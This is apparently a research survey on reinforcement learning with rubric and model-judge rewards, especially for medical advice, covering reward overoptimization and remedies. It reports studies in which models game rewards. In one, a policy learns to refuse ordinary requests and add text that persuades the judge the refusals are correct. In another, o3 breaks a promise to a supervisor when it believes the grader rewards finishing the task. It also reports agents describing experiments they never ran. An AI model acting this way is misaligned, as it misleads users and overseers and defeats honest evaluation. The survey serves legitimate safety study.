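A rubric can state what a good answer should contain, but its author cannot foresee every way an answer might go wrong. A response could meet every criterion in the bicarbonate rubric and then recommend a second drug that is dangerous for the patient. If the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, the response would still get the full reward.

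More criteria help only with mistakes that somebody anticipates. The pitfall criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference to the trained policy's score. If rubrics reward added material much more often than they penalize it, training also encourages the policy to keep adding more.

In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories, who also listed conditions that each paper had to meet. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a separate integrity check, most often because they described work that the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A scientist listing what a good follow-up must contain could easily omit the requirement that the experiments took place, because they would take it for granted.

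But none of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, so those conditions alone were enough to reject them. The experiment shows that agents can fail in serious and common ways, and that a grader may need access to the record of the work as well as the finished text. It doesn't show that a fraudulent paper would have passed.

Researchers have partial remedies. Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training, and Wu and colleagues train a critic to look for the mistake a response is most likely to contain. A judge that gives an overall rating can also penalize a mistake that the rubric omits. These remedies work only if the judge can detect the new mistake.

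### Gains from random rewards

The fourth argument is that if reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills a model already has, its success on mathematics is weak evidence that it can teach the judgement open-ended work requires.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points using rewards for correct answers. Rewarding incorrect answers also raised its accuracy.

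The effect depended largely on the model and the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. In a replication, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, made little difference to its instruction-tuned version, and eventually harmed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, the cap that GRPO places on each update. If the cap stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20%, a token at 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does often. For this Qwen model, that included code-style reasoning, which happened to help with mathematics.

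Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its choices. Memorization is another possible explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test the model could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen models switch to retrieving memorized answers.

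Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that *Spurious Rewards* and other reinforcement learning papers used incorrect baselines.

Some reported gains, especially from Qwen models on older mathematics tests, do not show that the reward taught the model anything. Comparisons between rewards, such as Su and colleagues' test of rules against a matching model, are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons with an untrained model. But this evidence does not establish the sceptic's broader claim that correct rewards never teach new skills. Bringing out a skill that a model seldom uses can also be valuable, in writing as much as in mathematics, but a random reward does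 not favour good habits over bad ones.

### Checkable and open-ended research

A sceptic can also cite evidence from how AI systems perform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They make this judgement about the automation of AI research and do not attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

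Their evidence is a study in which all three took part, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

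The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample, although a rerun of one with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the same failures. The main limitation is that the study measured performance at one point in time, so it can show a gap between engineering and research, but not that the gap is growing.

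Later results suggest that there is a gap. In *REE* (Xuan, 2026), agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 scientific problems, with an automatic score to guide them. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. They did this mostly by adapting or combining known methods. Welleck's agents, by contrast, had no score to improve and produced no acceptable paper. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so the missing score may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

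In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This complicates the sceptical reading, because the AI could judge the work better than it could do it, which is when a judge's reward might help. But if a judge gives every attempt the same failing grade, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and running hundreds of six-day attempts would be expensive.

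### Information from outside the model

The strongest reply to the sharpening argument is that in most of the disputed methods, the model does not reward itself. A reference answer, a doctor's rubric or a mathematician's grade can contain facts the policy lacks, so the limit on what a model can learn from itself does not apply. This may be why Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics worked better when they were based on reference answers.

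A stronger grader also adds information. When Song and colleagues used different models to write and grade answers, the gap widened with a more capable grader and narrowed with a more capable writer. A grader weaker than the writer did not always produce a positive gap. Peer models can therefore help if they have information the writer lacks.

Information can also come from human experts, programs, experiments and existing text. He and colleagues warn that reliable labels from experts become harder to obtain as models approach or surpass expert ability. In their preliminary tests, rewards that used the difference between solving and checking a problem kept improving the policy without the collapse seen under self-reward.

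The reply does not address the other objections. Even a rubric written by the best doctor is a proxy, and it omits mistakes that the doctor did not foresee.

### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about whether a substitute reward keeps tracking quality once a policy trains against it. Supporters of rubrics and learned judges expect better graders to stay accurate long enough to be useful. Those who combine these graders with automatic checkers expect the checkers to limit the damage when the graders fail. Sceptics expect the score to stop tracking quality. A fair test needs to track quality throughout the run, using a measure that is better than the reward and plays no part in training.

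It also matters whether experts notice the improvement. Many of the reported gains on open-ended tasks are measured by language-model judges, sometimes the same models that supplied the rewards. Such a gain could mean better work or a closer match to what the judge scores highly. Blind comparisons by doctors, lawyers, scientists and editors can help distinguish the two.

It is still disputed whether reinforcement learning adds anything to imitation. Seven yes-or-no verdicts convey at most seven bits of information about a response, far less than an expert's answer, but they concern the policy's own mistakes, which an expert's answer does not address. On long answers, likelihood rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric rewards did much better than imitation on medical questions, but the same judge supplied the rewards and scored the results. If imitating good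 examples works as well for the same cost, developers have little reason to risk training against an imperfect judge.

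## Does the reward still track quality after training against it?

Researchers first measured this for preference reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the "gold score", the large model's score for the same responses.

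The small model's reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the original model, measures how far the policy has moved. α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the small model's errors reduce that gain. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a lower β, so the peak came later and was higher. More comparisons also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

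Gao and colleagues note that errors unrelated to quality would only have slowed the rise in quality, so the small reward models must have made errors of another kind. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original policy had the same effect as stopping training early. Quality peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy for a 6B policy as for a 1.2B one, which does not support the idea that more capable policies exploit a given reward model sooner.

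### New credits that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar test on rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, with rubrics from Li and colleagues' RubricHub. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the policy's responses, but its grades were not used in training. Because the panel used the same rubrics, any difference between its reward and the training judge's comes from the judges.

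To separate real progress from exploited errors, they looked only at what the policy had just learned. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint but did not accept it at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. Then:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 10, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. The table compares this rate with each judge's errors on the original model's responses, as a share of all its verdicts.

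| Training judge | Field | Criteria wrongly accepted before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise without the policy learning new tricks. An inconsistent judge sometimes changes its verdict by chance, and a change from rejection to acceptance counts as a new credit even if the response is no better. As real improvements run out, these errors make up a larger share of new credits.

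However, HealthBench scores suggest that the medical policy did get worse when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The 14B and 32B policies earned higher rewards from the panel than the 7B policy, but their exploitation rates under GPT-4o-mini also rose by about 25 points.

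Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of a specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria into single requirements should reduce the first kind but would do little about the other two.

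### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly cannot penalize a fault the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel models compare the original model with the medical policy trained under the stronger judge, both with and without the rubric. The panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when it did not.

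The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Overall quality fell about twice as much when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to presence criteria, which a response meets by containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something is absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses also grew longer and contained more false claims.

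This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions for judging without a rubric also drew attention to the trained policy's weaknesses by telling judges to rank a long response with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a different instruction might have produced a smaller preference for the original model.

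The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both, as high as the panel members. Some of the stronger judge's credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. Each configuration had only one training run, so the results do not show how much would change with a different random seed.

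### Missing penalties or a faulty sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces the reversal in medicine but attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a serious failure with easier points. In one example, a user wrote that their baby had a fever, and the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

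The experiments used a 4B Qwen3 model and two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response makes the right decision for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
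| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria in one rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The last two rows use ProRubric, the paper's proposed method. It rewrites the criteria as a few groups, and a response earns credit for a group only if it meets all of that group's requirements. Each group also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit.

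Changing how the scores combine clearly helped, and shortening the responses barely did, but the best versions recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. The paper attributes the remaining loss to ProRubric still adding up its groups' scores. Its results cast doubt on that explanation, because putting every criterion in one group, which leaves nothing to add up, gave almost the same result. The omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could account for some of the remaining loss.

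Supervised fine-tuning on example responses to the same kind of prompts raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the original model's score. This avoided the problem, but an 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell by 12 points after fine-tuning on science examples.

The reversal is less certain outside medicine. When two judges compared science responses without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's response in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90.3%. In writing, both judges almost always chose the trained model's response.

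### Judges that reason, and policies that deceive them

If the judge is the weak point, one that reasons before grading might remain more reliable under training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason first with judges that don't under controlled conditions. GPT-OSS-120B had the same role as Gao and colleagues' large reward model. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these learned to output only a score. Others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and then improved through reinforcement learning.

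Before any policy was trained against them, the two kinds of judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 85.9 and 89.3. Training against them gave very different results. Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning earned nearly the maximum reward while its score from GPT-OSS-120B fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original model. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policies still exploited it.

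Policies trained against the reasoning judges received steadily higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B, with slow gains at first and rapid ones after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 responses from one such policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to deceive the judge. It consistently declined ordinary requests and added text designed to persuade the judge that declining was correct.

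The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. In the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Liu and colleagues revised GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to include warnings about the trick, but the model still failed to detect it.

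Imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning seems to have been essential. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone led to the usual rise and fall, and judges that reasoned only briefly also did worse. The imitating judges may have picked up GPT-OSS-120B's blind spots, so a policy that learned to fool them could fool GPT-OSS-120B too. The same risk applies to any study that measures quality with a stronger model, including those of Mahmoud and colleagues. Using a panel of models from three companies makes a shared blind spot less likely, but a person reading a few dozen responses would have noticed this one immediately.

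### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never discovers. Huang and colleagues, for instance, saw no exploitation of some answer-matching models that accept empty answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses that use the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

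A policy cannot learn from a trick it never tries, or from one the judge always rejects. Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. It uses trick A in 2% of them, and the judge accepts trick A 60% of the time. It uses trick B in 0.5%, and the judge accepts trick B 90% of the time. Trick A earns about 3.1 rewards per step and trick B about 1.2, so the policy should exploit trick A first, even though trick B fools the judge more easily.

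Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5B Qwen2.5 policy, seven judges and 14 tricks, which were kinds of empty or manipulative answer to mathematics problems. The untrained policy almost never produced such answers (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained small amounts of each. They calculated each trick's exposure before reinforcement learning began. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. Predicting from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right trick in 6 runs, and predicting from the policy's tendency to produce each trick would have done so in 2. In six further runs, they chose pairs of tricks on which exposure disagreed with one of these simpler predictions, and exposure correctly predicted the result in all six.

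All of the exploitation happened on hard problems. The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose that the judge gives 1 or 0 to each response in a group of eight and accepts a share q of them. An accepted response lies 1 − q above the group's average. Lyu and colleagues' version of GRPO uses the sample standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7), so the accepted response's advantage is:

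advantage = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts one of eight responses, that response has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of only 0.54. On a hard problem, where honest attempts usually fail, a fake answer may be the only one that earns a reward, so the update strongly favours it. On an easy problem, correct answers also earn rewards, so the update favours the fake less. If the judge accepts 65% of the policy's ordinary answers but only 60% of the fakes, training will on average make the fakes less common.

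Developers often remove easy questions because a policy has little to learn from them, but a flawed judge does the most damage on the hard questions that remain. The formula does not apply exactly to rubric rewards, which can take many values between 0 and 1, but a rare high score still gets a large advantage.

Exposure predicts only the first trick the policy adopts. In several runs, the policy later switched to another trick that the judge accepted more often. The experiments also covered only known tricks, one small policy and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They relied on fine-tuning to make the tricks common enough to matter.

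### Learning to side with the grader

The policies in these studies learned particular tricks. A more capable model might learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, regardless of what its users or developers want. Ordinary tests cannot detect this habit, because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures reward-seeking by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and reports that make opposite claims. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If each copy tends to write in the style its own grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader.

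Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more at later stages than at earlier ones, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. This trend was clear on some tests and weak or mixed on others. The model's preferences changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties.

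In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any invented documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. They show that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

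Training a model to exploit its rewards made the habit much stronger. For GPT-OSS-120B, the average gap between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

None of this involved rubrics or essays, and it does not show that training with a judge is worse in this respect than training with a checker. But it suggests that a more accurate grader would not be enough to prevent the habit, since following an accurate grader is an effective way to earn rewards. Test results are also harder to trust if a model can tell that it is being graded.

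### How well the remedies work

The best-supported remedy is a stronger judge, which cut the exploitation rate by more than half in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments and kept the HealthBench score from falling. But a stronger judge can be expensive, because it has to grade every response, and it cannot penalize faults that the rubric omits. Liu and colleagues also found that a policy can eventually exploit a judge much more capable than itself.

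Negative criteria address those omissions directly, but there is little evidence that they help much. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested adding them but did not test this, and the pitfall criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points. Negative criteria also take work to write.

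In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric fixed but ignore a random selection of its criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. They trained an 8B Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the model's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps.

| Training | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
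|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropping criteria reduced the decline but did not stop it, and it hardly changed the peak in medicine. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout to the end. Yang and colleagues also tried Tyagi and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses currently differ. It lowered the late average in medicine to 27.0, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

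Early stopping works only if developers can tell when to stop. The training reward is no guide, since it keeps rising. Yang and colleagues used a judge that costs at least 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge at all. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses to each prompt, and compute how probable those responses are with and without the rubric in view:

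gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the judge's reward was still rising.

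However, the gap measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric leaves something out. With the stronger judge, the gap kept improving to the end of a run, even though the panel liked the final model less than the original. Some runs may have no good stopping point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tracked the weighted-sum reward over time and found that appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

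Auditing a reward before training requires relatively few responses. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 to estimate how often the policy used each trick, about 5% of what one training run produces. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, simple edits to the untrained model's answers revealed the weakness of the weighted sum. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer who finds such a problem can change the reward before training begins, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics at this stage.

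But fixing one flaw may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick a policy had exploited, the policy turned to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. An audit of the starting model can also miss strategies that develop later. The deceptive responses in Liu and colleagues' study became effective only after hundreds of training steps, so the original model probably produced few or none. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend auditing models repeatedly during training as well.

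## Does it improve medical answers?

Researchers test medical language models with exam questions, which a program can grade, and with requests for advice, where the answers need a judge. Good exam results don't guarantee good advice. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Baichuan, notes that models with high scores on licensing exams often do worse at practical clinical decisions.

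### Training on examination questions

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, began with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination and Indian medical entrance examinations. They discarded easy and ambiguous questions and had GPT-4o rewrite the rest without the options, which left 40,000 problems with short reference answers. GPT-4o also judged whether responses matched the reference answers. In a manual check of 200 verdicts, it was right about 95% of the time, while a rule that searched the response for the reference answer was right 70% to 75% of the time.

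Chen and colleagues used half of the problems for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o attempted each one, and after a wrong answer it had to backtrack, try a new approach, check its work or correct it. They rewrote the successful attempts as continuous chains of thought and fine-tuned the policy on them. They used the other half for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response that skipped the thinking.

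Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's average score on seven medical and biological tests from 55.4% to 59.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.9%. The 70B model's score rose from 70.3% to 71.0% and then to 73.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore added 4.1 and 2.4 percentage points, but fine-tuning used only half of the training problems, so some of the gain may come from the extra problems. Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model reasoned at length. In a separate comparison, it added 3.6 points to a model that wrote long, self-correcting chains of reasoning, 2.6 to one that wrote short chains and 1.1 to one that wrote none.

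In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B Qwen2.5 base model without worked examples. They used 10,178 medical licensing exam questions and gave a reward of 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted response. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and answers did about as well on new questions from the same exam, but reinforcement learning scored about 8 points higher on the health questions in MMLU-Pro. But the fine-tuned model had learned to answer without reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of reasoning before answering.

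The policy also learned a shortcut, stating the answer at the start of its reasoning and then justifying it. When Zhang and colleagues penalized this, the policy learned other ways to reveal the answer early. They saw none of the self-checking that other researchers had reported in mathematics.

In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results in this line of work. They used GRPO to train two Llama 3.1 models, called AlphaMed, on about 19,000 questions from the US and Indian examinations. The reward was 1 for the correct answer letter and 0 otherwise, and the models saw no worked solutions.

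| Test (% correct) | Llama 8B | AlphaMed 8B | Llama 70B | AlphaMed 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing) | 58.7 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance) | 56.2 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 75.2 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 80.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 58.7 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 79.6 |
| GPQA, medical questions | 42.7 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 77.5 |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 13.0 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 32.6 |

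The gains extend to four tests whose questions weren't used in training. But training a model to imitate another model's reasoning can produce similar scores. In the same comparison, m1, a 7B model fine-tuned on chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1, scored 75.8% on MedQA and 19.8% on MedXpertQA without reinforcement learning. Because m1 started from a different model, the small difference in scores can't be attributed to the training method.

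Liu and colleagues also doubt that these tests measure reasoning well. They trained one model on only 2,400 easy questions, which the original model had already answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. The trained model still matched or outperformed the 8B HuatuoGPT-o1 on several tests.

### Reasoning or knowledge?

A model that improves by practising questions it can already answer is probably learning to use its knowledge better. Other studies support this explanation, including *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used tasks based on patient records. Reinforcement learning alone raised performance by more than 30 points, but the best model, which also had some fine-tuning, still did not outperform OpenAI's o3-mini on questions about laboratory results, risk and severity. The paper attributes this to missing medical knowledge,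 which the reward could not supply.

*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) found much the same with medical images. Reinforcement learning mainly made a model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt when it could already do so within several attempts. Supervised fine-tuning increased the number of questions the model could answer at all.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), however, found that reinforcement learning also made the medical facts in the chains of thought more accurate, because it favoured chains with fewer factual mistakes. This can happen without the model learning new facts. For example, training can make it recall the right dose more consistently.

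### How HealthBench grades advice

Medical benchmarks now include more than exam questions. The public tests in *InclusionMed* (2026), for example, include 525 queries from clinicians and 100 tasks in which an agent works with electronic patient records.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the usual test of free-form advice. Each of its 48,562 criteria carries points, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The score for a case is:

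score = points for all the criteria the response meets / total of the positive points

Suppose the positive criteria are worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and a dangerous recommendation subtracts 8. A response that meets the first two earns 12 of 15 points, or 0.80. If it also makes the dangerous recommendation, its score falls to 4/15, or 0.27.

GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion. OpenAI tested this grader against physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the test set contains 29,511 responses and 60,896 physician grades. Agreement is usually measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way. Random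 guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5.

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, model graders reached agreement scores of 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the original cases, compared with 0.728 among the physicians. The models came fairly close, but the physicians' own agreement was modest. In another part of the study, two physicians' scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average. Averaging over thousands of cases removes much of this noise from a benchmark score. The noise doesn't average out this way within a GRPO group, because GRPO ranks only a few responses to a single prompt.

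Agreement is higher on some other benchmarks. In *ClinConsensus*, the judge's macro-F1 averaged 0.826 against two groups of experts, over 82,500 decisions. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports 0.76 for individual criteria, but its grader's case scores correlated with physicians' scores at only 0.54. A grader can therefore be right about most criteria and still rank whole answers rather differently from a physician.

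### Dangerous errors that cost no points

Measuring agreement with physicians on the listed criteria does not reveal errors that no criterion covers. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often rubrics miss such errors. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of these reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

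On HealthBench, the most common result was a tie between the original and the altered answer. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The original scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types of alteration. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubric detected least well, although the reviewers agreed that these mattered. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score essentially unchanged. HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' queries, did little better than chance, probably because it has only about two criteria per question.

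Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each known type of error. It caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but the grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. The second used a program to split each answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each. On pairs where the rubric had detected no difference, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also found unsupported claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those were real errors.

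The results show that a policy could make many of these errors without losing any reward from a HealthBench-style rubric. The errors were artificial, so the results don't measure how often o3 makes them.

### Practising on simulated patients

Baichuan used rubrics of this kind to train its medical models. For M2, which has 32 billion parameters, clinical experts selected criteria from a language model's drafts and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Baichuan then trained a rubric generator on an expanded set of these examples to write criteria for any prompt or point in a conversation. On 100 cases, GPT-4.1 judged the generator's criteria to be 92.7% consistent with the experts' choices, but a criterion only had to address the same aspect of the answer to count as consistent.

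M2 first went through supervised fine-tuning on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical. Reinforcement learning followed in three stages. The first used problems with definite answers, in mathematics, programming and medicine. In the second, a judge graded medical answers against generated rubrics. M2 tended to cover everything, so Baichuan added a bonus for brevity:

bonus = 4 / √(length of the response)

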